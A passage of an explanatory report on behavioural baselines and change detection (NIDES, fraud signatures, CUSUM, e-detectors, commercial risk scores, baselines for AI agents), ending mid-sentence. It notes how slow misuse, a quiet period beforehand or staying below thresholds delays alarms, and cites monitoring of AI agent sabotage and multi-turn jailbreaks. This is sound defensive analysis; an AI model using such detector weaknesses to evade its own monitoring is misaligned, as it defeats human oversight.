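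The final score, T², is the average of the squared S values. If three measures have S values of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6, T² is (0.36 + 2.56 + 6.76) ÷ 3, or about 3.2. Because the values are squared, the largest one contributes 70% of the total. T² is about 1 when a user behaves normally. NIDES keeps a history of each user's T² and uses it to set the limits for its warnings.

With 50 measures, however, the average can hide a severe anomaly in one of them. If one S is at its maximum of 4 and the other 49 measures are normal, T² rises only from 1 to 1.3. If the measures were independent, chance alone would give T² a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a rise of 0.3 would be unremarkable. If the squared S values of all 50 measures averaged 1.6, each measure would look almost normal, but T² would be 3 standard deviations above its usual level. The score is therefore much better at detecting changes that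 affect many habits at once, as when a stranger takes over an account, than at detecting an employee's change in a single habit.

Javitz and Valdes report that NIDES performed very well on SRI's own computers, on a federal agency's mainframe and in Safeguard, but they give no detection rates. They define a detection rate by running one user's normal records against another user's profile and counting how many NIDES flags. This simulates a sudden account takeover, so it cannot show whether NIDES would detect a gradual change in the account owner's behaviour.

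### How much space a profile needs

The tables of past Q values need little space. If each of 50 measures has 32 intervals and each interval takes four bytes, the tables take 6.4 kilobytes per user.

A complete NIDES profile on SRI's computers was much larger, at about 100 kilobytes. *Next Generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES) Software Users Manual* (Anderson, Frivold and colleagues, 1994) lists what else an administrator can view in a profile, including the categories of each measure, the current day's counts and the table of past T² values. The categories probably account for much of the difference, since NIDES keeps a separate count for each file name in a profile, and some users have hundreds.

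Even 100 kilobytes is small compared with the original data. A user with 2,000 records a day produces 360,000 records in 180 days, so the profile uses less than a third of a byte per record. The profiles of 2,000 users would fit in 200 megabytes. NIDES could update one user's profile in about a second, so it could update all 2,000 overnight.

### What a NIDES profile leaves out

The most important information that NIDES discards is the order of events. A user who reads a customer list and then connects to an outside computer produces practically the same frequencies as one who connects first and reads the list afterwards, but only the first user could send the list over that connection. NIDES relies on its rule base to detect sequences known to be dangerous, and it has no record of which sequences are normal for a user.

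Javitz and Valdes considered storing a record of each user's event sequences, but the number of possible sequences grows too quickly. With only 20 basic events, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three. Most users would produce any particular sequence too rarely to give a reliable estimate of its frequency.

The profile also loses information about which behaviours occur together. In one of the report's examples, a user works from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. and opens a certain file every day, but only in the hour after lunch. If the file is suddenly used heavily at 9 a.m., NIDES doesn't flag this as unusual, because the file and the working hour are each familiar. It could treat each pair of file and hour as a separate category, but this has the same problem as tracking sequences. A user with 100 commands and 1,000 files has 100,000 possible pairs of command and file.

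Wisdom and Sense, a system from Los Alamos National Laboratory, stored short sequences of events in a tree and removed the rare sequences. An event could be as simple as a user name or the time of a login, so the tree recorded combinations as well as order. To keep the tree manageable, the system usually built a single one for all users from only the past few days of data, which meant giving up individual profiles and a long history.

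*Cyber Dynamics I* (Rahman, Bandara and Shetty, 2026) presents a method that reduces each period of network activity to a few numbers describing, for example, how much activity there is, how varied it is and how it is organised. The detector evaluates both these numbers and how they change from one period to the next, so it can distinguish two histories that contain the same periods in a different order. It discards the order of events within each period. The method describes whole networks and would need adapting before it could profile individual users.

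For detecting slow misuse, the loss of daily volume is at least as serious. Most NIDES measures are shares, which stay the same if a user does 10% more of everything. The intensity measures respond to volume, but they cover only about the last hour or two and count log records of every kind. Suppose the user in the earlier example normally produces 2,000 log records a day and has gone from 40 files a day to 70. If each file access produces one record, the 30 extra records increase the daily total by only 1.5%.

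Haystack, a system from about 1990, tested for trends by comparing a user's latest 5 sessions with the latest 20 on measures such as the number of files accessed. If the user in the example has one session a day, the latest 5 sessions average 5 more files than the 15 before them. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about that size, so the test would usually miss the rise.

### Signatures that change with every call

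Telephone companies developed a similar profile, called an account signature, to detect fraud. In *Signature-Based Methods for Data Streams*, Cortes and Pregibon (2001) describe five years of work on such signatures and discuss how to treat outliers and whether to update a signature at fixed times or after each event.

*Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, by Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, argues for updating an account's signature, a stored summary of its calling behaviour, after every call. The signature takes all past calls into account but gives recent ones more weight. A system that compares each day's total with a limit cannot react until the day is over, and it ignores earlier days. Experienced fraudsters also expect such limits and keep their activity on any one account below them.

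The signature estimates how likely each kind of call is for a particular account. It can cover the length of calls, the time between them, the hour, the day of the week, the number called and the method of payment. Because each account gets the same small amount of space, the signature keeps only the most likely numbers called and their probabilities.

Unlike a NIDES profile, a signature can keep selected combinations of features. Cahill and colleagues give an example that uses ten ranges of call length, peak or off-peak time, and incoming or outgoing direction. A full description requires 31 sets of probabilities: one for call length, ten for time of day (one per range of length), and 20 for direction (one per combination of length and time). If direction depends on time of day but not on length, it needs only two sets, and the total falls to 13. The remaining estimates are also more reliable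 because each draws on more calls.

Cahill and colleagues also use records of known fraud to design the signature. For instance, they choose the boundaries between ranges of call length to best separate legitimate accounts from fraudulent ones. SRI had too few examples of real attacks to do anything similar, and Javitz and Valdes doubted that future attacks would resemble past ones. A signature designed around known fraud is less suited to detecting new kinds of fraud, which might change call lengths only within a single range and leave the signature unchanged.

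Updating after every call can also let a thief change the signature quickly. If each new call gets a weight of 5% and all the earlier calls together keep 95%, 14 new calls make up about half of the signature. A customer who makes one call a day needs two weeks to make that many, but a thief with a stolen phone could make them in an afternoon. The signature would then describe the thief about as well as the customer. NIDES avoids this problem during the day because it updates its long-term profile only at midnight. A telephone company can reduce the weight of each call or leave suspicious calls out of the update, but both make the signature slower to follow legitimate changes.

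### Daily and weekly cycles

Suppose a user opens an average of 40 files on working days, with a standard deviation (sd) of 10, and none at weekends. A profile that combines all seven days has an average of about 29 files and an sd of about 20. Forty files on a Saturday are then only 0.6 sd above average, although this user has never worked on a Saturday. Combining the days also raises the limit of 3 sd above average, as mixing Keller's activity with her agent's did. In this example, the limit rises from 70 files to about 88.

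Separate baselines for working days and weekends solve this problem. A finer division leaves less data for each baseline. A profile with its own entry for each of the 168 hours in a week receives only about 26 observations per entry in 180 days. With a half-life of 30 days, these count for less than seven observations at full weight. *Signature Based Fraud Detection System* (2008), a European Patent Office publication, describes a more flexible method, in which signatures contain values for chosen parts of a longer period, along with the position of each part. A company could store one value for working hours and another for weekends, and later update them by weighted averaging.

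A signature that is updated after every call has to account for the time of day, because by noon its latest calls all come from the morning. *Method and apparatus for updating records in a database system* (Lambert, Pinheiro and Sun, 2003), a Lucent patent, combines updates after each event with a model of how behaviour depends on time.

Monthly and yearly cycles are harder to learn because six months of history contain only six month-ends and at most one year-end. If the weight of past activity halves every 30 days, last year's accounts season has less than a thousandth of its original weight when the next one begins. A user's behaviour can instead be compared with that of colleagues who go through the same busy period.

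### Profiles of peer groups

A peer-group profile describes what is normal for people with similar jobs. NIDES can keep profiles of groups as well as individuals, and Javitz and Valdes suggest that group profiles may be enough where everyone in a job uses the computer in essentially the same way. Anderson and colleagues recommend comparing users with their group to detect those who misuse their own privileges, because the misuse may already count as normal in a user's own profile.

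A group baseline is much harder for one person to shift. If someone in a group of 20 raises their daily count by 30 files, the group's average rises by only 1.5. A group baseline can also prevent false alarms. If every accountant's count rises to 70 files a day in the last week of the year, none of them stands out when the detector compares each accountant with the others.

Comparing people with their colleagues can mislead because people differ from one another more than they differ from their own past. Suppose colleagues open an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 15 between them. A typical member who rises to 70 files is then 2 standard deviations above the average. Someone who goes from 20 files to 50 has made the same increase but is only 0.7 standard deviations above the average. A third person who has always opened 70 for good reasons looks as suspicious as the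 first. The detector can avoid some of these errors by calculating how far each person has moved from their own baseline and then checking whether their colleagues have moved by a similar amount.

Cahill and colleagues warn that dividing accounts into groups can improve detection but gives experts more limits to set and review. A person placed in the wrong group may trigger alarms constantly or never.

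### ProvAgent: a centre and a permitted radius

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a shared profile to the parts of a computer system. Its detector starts from a graph of which programs, files and network connections have interacted. It groups running programs by name, files by file name and connections by port number. All copies of the web server nginx, for example, belong to one identity class and share one profile.

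A neural network converts the behaviour of each item in the graph into a list of 32 numbers, which represents a point in space. Yan and colleagues train the network to place items of the same class close together and items of different classes far apart. The centre of a class is the average of its points during a period without attacks. The permitted radius of the class is the smallest distance from the centre that includes at least 98% of those points. The baseline for a class therefore consists of 33 numbers, 32 for the centre and one for the radius, although ProvAgent also keeps the individual points and the original records for later investigation.

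ProvAgent flags an item if it lies outside the radius of its own class or closer to the centre of another class. If a program named nginx behaves like a file-search tool, the alert can include the name of the tool it resembles. Classes with more varied behaviour get a larger radius, just as NIDES allows a wider range of normal Q values for an erratic user.

ProvAgent preserves part of the order of events, because its network receives a description of each item's interactions in chronological order. The centre and radius don't record which individual in a class did what, or how behaviour changed over time. ProvAgent also scales the counts of each type of action to remove differences in volume. A program that reads ten files for every one it writes gets the same action values whether it handles 11 files or 11,000. The timing measures might reveal the difference, but a steady rise in volume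 could easily go unnoticed.

Yan and colleagues tested ProvAgent on seven data sets from US government exercises in which experts attacked computers during normal use. It found between 3.5% and 60% of the items that were part of an attack, but only 0.4% to 1.4% of its alerts concerned such items. Most competing detectors raised far more false alarms. Two competitors, Kairos and Orthrus, raised at most nine false alarms on any data set but never found more than ten attack-related items. ProvAgent is a reasonable compromise, but about 99 in 100 of its alerts are false, so the paper's description of them as "high-fidelity" is generous.

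Many of the false alarms occur because the points leave out so much information. Yan and colleagues found that ProvAgent confuses programs that make similar requests to the operating system, such as mv, which moves files, and sleep, which only waits.

A group of AI agents then investigates the alerts. On five days with attacks, the initial alerts covered 14 of 49 known traces of the attackers. After the investigation, the total was 33 with one language model and 40 with another. ProvAgent carries its description of normal behaviour from one day to the next, but the agents investigate each day separately, so they may fail to connect the parts of an attack that lasts several days. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest linking alerts across days in future work.

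## How small deviations are added up over weeks

A profile shows how far today's behaviour is from normal, but a slow change may never produce a day that looks unusual by itself. On day 24 of the earlier example, the user reads 52 files instead of the usual 40. That is 1.2 standard deviations (sd) above normal, and about one normal day in nine is at least as busy. But the counts for days 11 to 24 average 0.875 sd above normal, and 14 normal days would average that high only about once in 1,900 times. A detector that tests each day separately misses this change, no matter how many months of history it has.

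Willbanks says long-term baselines reveal how risk accumulates, but a detector must also keep a record of deviations from the baseline. Two old statistical methods, the exponentially weighted average and CUSUM, keep this record as a single number per measure. Commercial products more often add up alerts in a risk score.

In the formulas below, z(t) is the deviation on day t, measured in standard deviations. For the file-reading user, z(t) is the day's count minus 40, divided by 10. The baseline stays fixed at its level from before day 1.

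### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted average E combines each new deviation with the previous average:

E(t) = λ × z(t) + (1 − λ) × E(t − 1)

If λ, the weight given to today's deviation, is 0.1 (10%), yesterday's deviation has a weight of 9% and the day before's 8.1%, so the weight halves every 6.6 days. NIDES reduces the weight of old data in the same way, but does so to keep its baseline up to date. This method keeps the baseline fixed and applies the decay only to the deviations.

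Averaging cancels out much of the random variation. A single day's deviation has a standard deviation of 1, while E has a standard deviation of √(λ ÷ (2 − λ)), or 0.23 for λ = 0.1. An alarm limit at three times the standard deviation of E is therefore 0.69 sd. Ignoring random variation, the file-reading user passes this limit on day 22, after about 127 extra files. If λ is 0.5, older days count for so little that the alarm comes only on day 36. With λ = 1 there is no averaging, so the method is the same as the daily 3-sd test and the alarm comes on day 60.

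An exponentially weighted average is slower to detect a rise that follows a quiet period. If the user reads only 30 files a day for a month, E falls to nearly −1, and a later rise must first make up this deficit. An employee who knew this could make a theft harder to detect by reading fewer files in the weeks before it.

Statisticians have tried more elaborate weights. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) compared one such scheme with plain exponentially weighted averages set to have the same variance. The plain version usually detected changes sooner.

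### CUSUM

CUSUM dates from 1954, when the statistician E. S. Page proposed it for industrial inspection. It keeps a running total C, which starts at zero:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Each day the detector adds the day's deviation, z, to a running total, C, and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. It raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit, h. On normal days z is around zero, so C falls toward zero. If z stays above k, C grows every day. C can't fall below zero, so a quiet month doesn't offset later deviations.

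With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the file-reading user's total develops as follows, again without random variation:

| Day | Files read | z | z − k | C | Extra files so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28 |
| 11 | 45.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 33 |
| 15 | 47.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 60 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 105 |
| 23 | 51.5 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 4.55 | 138 |
| 24 | 52 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 5.25 | 150 |

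CUSUM raises the alarm on day 24, when the user has read 150 extra files, while the daily 3-sd test does so only on day 60, after 915 extra files. CUSUM also gives investigators a rough starting date, which is the last day its total was at zero. In this case that was day 10, nine days after the rise began.

Random variation narrows the gap between the two methods from 36 days to 11. The daily test, as calculated earlier, has a 50% chance of raising an alarm by day 31, when the user has read about 250 extra files. On the same assumptions, CUSUM reaches 50% around day 20, after about 105 extra files, so it still prevents more than half of the loss.

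A thief who increases the daily count more slowly can take more files before CUSUM raises the alarm. If the count rises by a twentieth of a file a day, without random variation, CUSUM raises the alarm on day 145, after about 530 extra files. The daily test would take 600 days, by which time there would be about 9,000 extra files.

Security researchers have long used CUSUM, mainly on network traffic. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of methods like CUSUM, includes port scans and attempts to overload a service among its cybersecurity examples. These attacks tend to cause far more abrupt changes than an employee who reads a few more files each week.

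### Speed against false alarms

Engineers judge these methods by their average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. The settings h and k determine both lengths.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. SAS, a statistics software company, publishes average run lengths for CUSUM. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a user whose behaviour hasn't changed causes a false alarm every 335 days on average, and a lasting increase of 1 sd takes an average of 8.4 days to detect. With h = 5, these averages become 931 and 10.4 days, and with h = 6, they become 2,553 and 12.4 days. Each step therefore makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only two days to detection. Even at 931 days, a company with 2,000 users would get about two false alarms a day.

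The choice of k depends on how large a change the company wants to detect. In *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the size of that change, so the usual k = 0.5 is meant for an increase of 1 sd. This follows from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a day's count after an increase of δ standard deviations divided by its probability under normal behaviour. For normally distributed counts, the logarithm of this ratio is δ × (z − δ/2). With k = δ/2, CUSUM therefore adds up the evidence for an increase, apart from a constant factor.

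Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo recount in *E-detectors* (2022) that, if both distributions are known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average time between false alarms. A thief is unlikely to choose exactly the increase for which the company set k, so CUSUM's performance with other increases also matters. The next table gives the average number of days until an alarm for three CUSUM settings from SAS and for a daily 3-sd test, whose figures follow from the normal distribution.

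| Method | No change | 2.5 extra files a day | 5 extra | 10 extra | 20 extra | 30 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily 3-sd test | 741 | 336 | 161 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 737 | 84 | 29 | 11 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 931 | 142 | 38 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | 716 | 206 | 68 | 13 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

CUSUM helps most with small, lasting increases. For an increase of 30 files a day, it makes almost no difference whether the detector adds up deviations. The table also shows that a thief can't safely hide by staying below k. Without random variation, five extra files a day would never raise the total when k is 0.5, but with it, a run of busy days triggers an alarm after 38 days on average.

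The column for 2.5 extra files shows how much CUSUM depends on an accurate baseline, because it adds up small errors in the baseline as well as real changes in behaviour. If the profile puts an honest user's average 2.5 files too low, the user's normal activity registers as a permanent increase of 0.25 sd, and false alarms come every 142 days instead of every 931. A baseline from 30 days of data has a typical error of 10 ÷ √30, or 1.8 files, so about one user in twelve would have a baseline at least 2.5 files too low. With 180 days of data, the typical error is only 0.7 files. CUSUM therefore needs a long history to keep baseline errors small.

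A company can also start the total above zero for people it has reason to watch, such as employees who have handed in their notice. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, starts a CUSUM that tracks both increases and decreases at 2.5, with h = 5. It detects an increase of 1 sd in 6.4 days on average, compared with 10.4 days when it starts at zero. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 days.

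More complicated versions of CUSUM seem to offer little advantage. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) recalculated the performance of versions that also raise an alarm after certain patterns of recent values. It found no convincing reason to use these instead of the standard version with k = 0.5.

A wrong assumption about the data can make CUSUM slower than a test that adds up nothing. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to text from language models to find where a false claim begins. A CUSUM with a likelihood ratio learned from examples took 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) to detect the false claims it caught. A test of each token alone took 31 at the same rate of false alarms, while a CUSUM that assumed its 33 input measures were normally distributed took 41.

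Settings that work on one system may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on conversations with one language model and applied it unchanged to two others. The rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. Daily file counts are simpler than conversations, but a company shouldn't expect one pair of settings to suit both its accountants and its AI agents.

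### Combining different kinds of evidence

A thief may read slightly more files, log in slightly later and sometimes visit a new server. Likelihood ratios put these signals on a common scale. Suppose users open an unfamiliar server on 1% of normal days and on 10% of days when they are stealing data. Opening one is ten times as likely during a theft, so it adds the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3, to the evidence. A day without it subtracts about 0.1. On the same scale, with k = 0.5, a day's file count has to be 2.8 sd above average to add 2.3. The 10% is hard to estimate because companies have few confirmed thefts.

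*SafeDream* (2026) uses this approach to detect attempts to talk a language model out of its safety rules over several messages (jailbreaks). It converts the risk score of each message to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an attack to the probability of no attack. It then subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds up the results as in CUSUM.

Simple addition is correct only if the signals are independent. If four independent measures are each 0.5 sd above normal, their total is 2.0. The sum has a standard deviation of 2, so this total is 1 sd above normal. CUSUM would detect this in about 10 days, compared with 38 days for one of the measures alone.

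Now suppose the measures are files opened, megabytes read, folders visited and minutes connected. Someone who opens more files will usually score higher on all four. If each pair has a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the sum is 3.7. The same total of 2.0 is then only 0.54 standard deviations above normal, so the four measures together are hardly better than one.

A detector that ignores the correlation counts the same evidence up to four times. Its combined score then varies almost twice as much as expected, and with k = 0.5 and h = 5, false alarms come about every 35 days instead of every 931. The detector can estimate the correlations from the user's history if the profile stores the covariances.

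### Risk scores in commercial products

Commercial risk scores often do not account for such correlations. ManageEngine, a software vendor, describes a score that adds four kinds of risk, each with its own weight and rate of decay: insider threats, account compromise, suspicious logins and data theft. However, ManageEngine lists repeated login failures as a sign of both account compromise and suspicious logins, so a single forgotten password could raise two of the four. Insider threats and data theft overlap even more.

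Google's security product limits this problem by taking the highest detection score in a sliding window and adding only 0.2 times the sum of the others, according to *Adoption Guide* (Ninichuck, 2026), written by a Google employee. In the guide's example, a user has one detection with a score of 90 and 25 detections with a score of 30 each. The total is 90 + 0.2 × 750 = 240, whereas simple addition would give 840.

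The reduction applies equally to repeated and independent evidence, which makes slow misuse harder to detect. By default, a detection too minor for an alert scores 15, and an alert scores 40. A user with one minor detection on each of seven days scores 15 + 0.2 × 90 = 33, less than a user with a single alert.

Ninichuck also warns of a feedback loop. Engineers can write rules that respond to a high risk score, but the resulting detection may itself raise the score. One of his sample rules therefore gives its detection a score of zero.

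Scores also fade with time, and the faster they fade, the less they can add up. A score that halves every day can never exceed twice the amount added daily, however long the misuse lasts. Splunk's *How behavioral analytics service calculates risk scores*, last updated in 2023, describes a much slower rate, in which each anomaly's score is multiplied by 0.95 for every day of age, giving a half-life of 13.5 days. But Splunk ignores anomalies older than seven days, although they still have 70% of their original score at that age.

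This cut-off reduces a fairly long memory to a short window. Suppose an account causes one medium anomaly, worth 50 points, every eight days. Each anomaly expires before the next one occurs, so the score never exceeds 50, even after six months. Without the cut-off, the score would climb to almost 150. According to Splunk's documentation, a newer version bases the score on "recent findings".

Splunk then rescales the scores so that the riskiest entity has 100. Some entity therefore has the maximum score even in a week without misuse. An employee's score can also stay level while their behaviour gets worse, if other people's scores rise too.

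Slower decay would not be enough to catch the file-reading user. These risk scores add up only the anomalies that some other test has flagged. A 3-sd test would probably flag nothing for the first 30 days, so the risk score would have nothing to add up. A product could get closer to CUSUM by flagging every day more than 1 sd above average and giving each a low score. It would then flag a normal user on 16% of days, while the rate for the file-reading user would rise to 58% by day 24.

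### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is meant to be used once. If a detector repeats the test after every observation and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm grows with each repetition.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on a system in which one AI model grades another's work. To check whether the grader had changed, Li regularly had it grade a fixed set of answers that people had already graded. In runs where nothing changed, a standard test on a rolling window, repeated after every new grade, raised false alarms 75% of the time on one data set and 67% on another.

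Li's alternative, called an e-process, raised false alarms in about 3% of runs. It can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly stakes part of their money on the next observation being higher than normal, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

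Li also tested Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, with a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare. Page–Hinkley detected a subtle change of grader in 8% of runs on the first data set and 40% on the second, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process. The grader changed suddenly in all of these runs, so they don't show how well either method detects a slow rise.

An e-process tests whether anything has changed since the start, but misuse can begin on any day. Shin and colleagues therefore proposed the e-detector, in which a new gambler with one dollar joins every day. The detector tracks either the gamblers' total fortune or the largest single fortune. If nothing changes, the expected total after t days is at most t dollars. They use this to prove that with an alarm limit of b dollars, the average time to a false alarm is at least b days.

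CUSUM is a special case. If the gamblers bet on an increase of 1 sd, each fortune is multiplied by e^(z − 0.5) every day, and the logarithm of the largest fortune gives the CUSUM total with k = 0.5. A limit of h = 5 corresponds to e⁵, or 148 dollars, so the guarantee is 148 days. SAS's figure of 931 days is much longer, but it applies only to independent, normally distributed counts. To guarantee 931 days, h must be 6.84. The file-reading user would then be caught on day 27 instead of day 24, after reading about 40 more files.

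In return, the guarantee no longer requires a normal distribution, only that extreme counts are no more likely than under one. The days don't have to be fully independent, but the expected count must stay at the baseline whatever happened the day before. A busy two-week project violates this condition. For other data, Shin and colleagues offer bets that need only an upper and lower limit on the values. They applied one to the points difference in a basketball team's games, assuming only that the difference never exceeded 80, and detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season.

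Averaging several e-detectors gives another e-detector. A company could therefore average one tuned to small increases with one tuned to large increases, instead of choosing a single k.

E-detectors also keep early false alarms rare, which an average alone does not guarantee. A rule that wrongly flags half of all users on their first day and the other half after 1,861 days also has an average time to a false alarm of 931 days. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector with limit b has a probability of at most t/b of raising a false alarm by day t. With b = 931, that is at most about 3.2% in the first 30 days.

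All of this assumes that normal behaviour and the right measure to watch are already known. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Its detector estimates normal behaviour from a set of earlier observations. In the paper's experiments, 30 were enough to control false alarms, though the mathematical guarantee holds only as the set becomes large. Before each new observation, the detector uses the previous ones to choose what kind of change to bet on. In tests on three data sets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, it detected changes sooner than fixed measures did at the same rate of false alarms. For user profiles, it could help detect misuse that nobody thought to measure in advance.

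The guarantees cover only users whose behaviour does not change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) applied two e-detectors to 405 recorded runs of AI models that adapt themselves during use. The runs contained no outside disturbance, but the models' own adaptation violated the assumption that nothing was changing. Both detectors raised alarms in all 405 runs, even with a limit of 100,000. The guarantees also cover only the first false alarm, not how many follow if the detector restarts after each one.

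An employee who moves to a busier job and reads 50 files a day would trigger CUSUM after about ten days, just as a thief would. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found the same problem in simulations of AI agents, where a detector with a fixed baseline flagged legitimate learning. When they used a moving baseline instead, the detector missed slow sabotage.

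## How a baseline is started and kept current without absorbing harmful change

Every profile system must balance a fixed baseline against a moving one. This is difficult from the start because the detector has no history to compare a new employee or agent with.

### New users and new agents

A default profile for the whole company can stand in for the missing history, but the average of a new person's immediate colleagues usually fits better. As the person's own days accumulate, the detector can shift its estimate from the group's average to theirs:

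estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n ÷ (n + s² ÷ g²)

Here n is the number of days observed, s is the sd of one person's daily counts, and g is the sd between colleagues. With the earlier figures of 10 files for s and 15 for g, the person's own average gets 69% of the weight after one day. One day of someone's own behaviour is more informative than the group's average because colleagues differ from each other more than one person varies from day to day.

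The alarm limit should be wider at first, because the estimate may be wrong. The next table gives a 3-sd limit that includes both the daily variation and the uncertainty about the new person:

| Days observed | Weight of own average | Alarm limit above the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 54 files |
| 1 | 69% | 39 files |
| 5 | 92% | 33 files |
| 14 | 97% | 31 files |
| 30 | 99% | 30 files |

If the group's average is 40 files a day, a new employee could read 94 on the first day without raising an alarm, while an established user with the same average could read only 70. A tighter limit would catch more early misuse but would also flag newcomers who simply work faster than their colleagues.

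Two weeks of history is less adequate than this table suggests, because the table's figures assume a known daily sd. An sd calculated from 14 days is typically wrong by about 20%. If it is 20% too low, a limit set at 3 sd is really at 2.4 sd, and one normal day in 122 exceeds it instead of one in 741. CUSUM, the running total of deviations, needs an even more accurate starting baseline. After 14 days, more than one user in six would have a baseline at least 2.5 files too low, compared with one in twelve after 30 days. Two weeks also contain only two Mondays and often no month-end.

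In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Salesforce's speakers advised security teams to expect noisy alerts for about the first 14 days after a new agent starts running. They wanted teams to include this warm-up period in their procedures so that investigators would not lose trust in the detector on its first day. Salesforce does not appear to have published data supporting the figure, such as false-alarm rates by agent age. It may be a sound rule of thumb for Agentforce, but other companies have no basis for copying it unchanged.

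AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a baseline period of two to four weeks, also without supporting measurements. The same number of days can produce very different amounts of data. In 14 days, an agent that runs once a night produces 14 observations, and one that runs 500 times a day produces 7,000. A better rule would require a minimum number of runs and enough calendar time to include the agent's weekly cycle.

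Some agents do not run long enough for any warm-up, a problem that Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* also raises. The earlier remedy of profiling the template, which outlasts them, applies here too. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, describes the same approach for Kubernetes, which runs programs in disposable units called pods. Pods on a busy system may last only minutes or hours, so he attaches the profile to the deployment that creates them. Hirschberg is the chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells a product that works this way.

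Anything that happens during the warm-up can become part of the baseline. If a new employee starts copying client data in the first week, the detector will learn to treat that as normal for this person. Comparison with colleagues gives some protection, as do fixed rules that apply from the first day. According to NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation for an open-source agent tool, false alarms are inevitable in the first few days after the warm-up, or "learning mode", ends, especially for agents that people use irregularly.

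### New jobs, busy seasons and new models

When an established user or agent changes, the detector can reset the baseline or relearn it. A reset discards the old baseline and starts another warm-up. Relearning keeps the old baseline and adjusts it towards the new behaviour.

A transfer to another department justifies a reset, because a person's behaviour in the old job is a poor guide to their behaviour in the new one. The detector can start the new baseline from the average behaviour of the new colleagues, using the transfer date in the staff records. It should reset only the measures that the job affects. An accountant who moves to sales will open different files but has no obvious reason to start logging in from another country. Keeping a copy of the old profile also helps the detector detect whether the person continues to open the old department's files.

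Seasonal work can raise a baseline enough to hide later unusual activity. Suppose an accountant who normally reads 40 files a day reads 70 a day for 20 working days, and the baseline updates each working day with a half-life of 30 days. By the end of the season, the baseline has risen to 51, so reading ten more files a day than usual would then look normal. The detector can avoid this by pausing updates to individual baselines during the season and comparing each person with their peers instead.

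When an agent gets a new language model, *Recursive Governance* (2026) prescribes a complete reset. The company suspends the agent, discards its baseline, clears the recent activity waiting for comparison, and builds a new baseline in a validation run. The rule allows no exceptions for agents in the two highest-priority tiers. The reset avoids comparing the new model with its predecessor's baseline, but the agent can't work until it passes validation.

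A company can reduce the interruption by testing the new version before the switch. *RADE* (2026) recommends running both versions on a permanent set of test requests and on a fresh set. It proposes measuring change as the share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 30 out of 1,000 requests get a different outcome, the measure is 3%, and someone should look at those 30. This measure misses changes in the content of an answer when both versions answer the request.

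*AgentAssay* (2026) compares behaviour in more detail by turning each run into a list of numbers that describe, among other things, which tools the agent used. It then compares the averages of the two versions using Hotelling's T², a test that, unlike the T² score in NIDES, accounts for which measures usually vary together. The approach relies on an agent's pattern of tool use staying fairly stable even though its exact words differ in every run.

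### Changes that nobody announces

These tests help only if the company knows that the model is about to change. Many agents use a model hosted by an outside provider, which can update it without changing the address the agent sends requests to. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) treats this as a risk to the software supply chain. It cites earlier research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The paper proposes automatic gates that block an update if the model fails set standards, but customers can use a gate only if the provider lets them stay on the old version.

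Even a dated model name may not guarantee constant behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" in May and June 2026. The effect under study averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced model update, but it reports no confirmation from OpenAI, and a fault in the experiment could also produce eight exact zeros.

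In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue for versioned profiles of AI systems, partly because a system's behaviour may change while its public name stays the same. The profile's version history therefore needs to reflect observed behaviour as well as the provider's labels.

One way to build such a history is to ask the model the same questions at regular intervals. If the answers change, the cause is probably the model or the equipment that runs it, because the users' work has no influence on the questions. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor on this principle:

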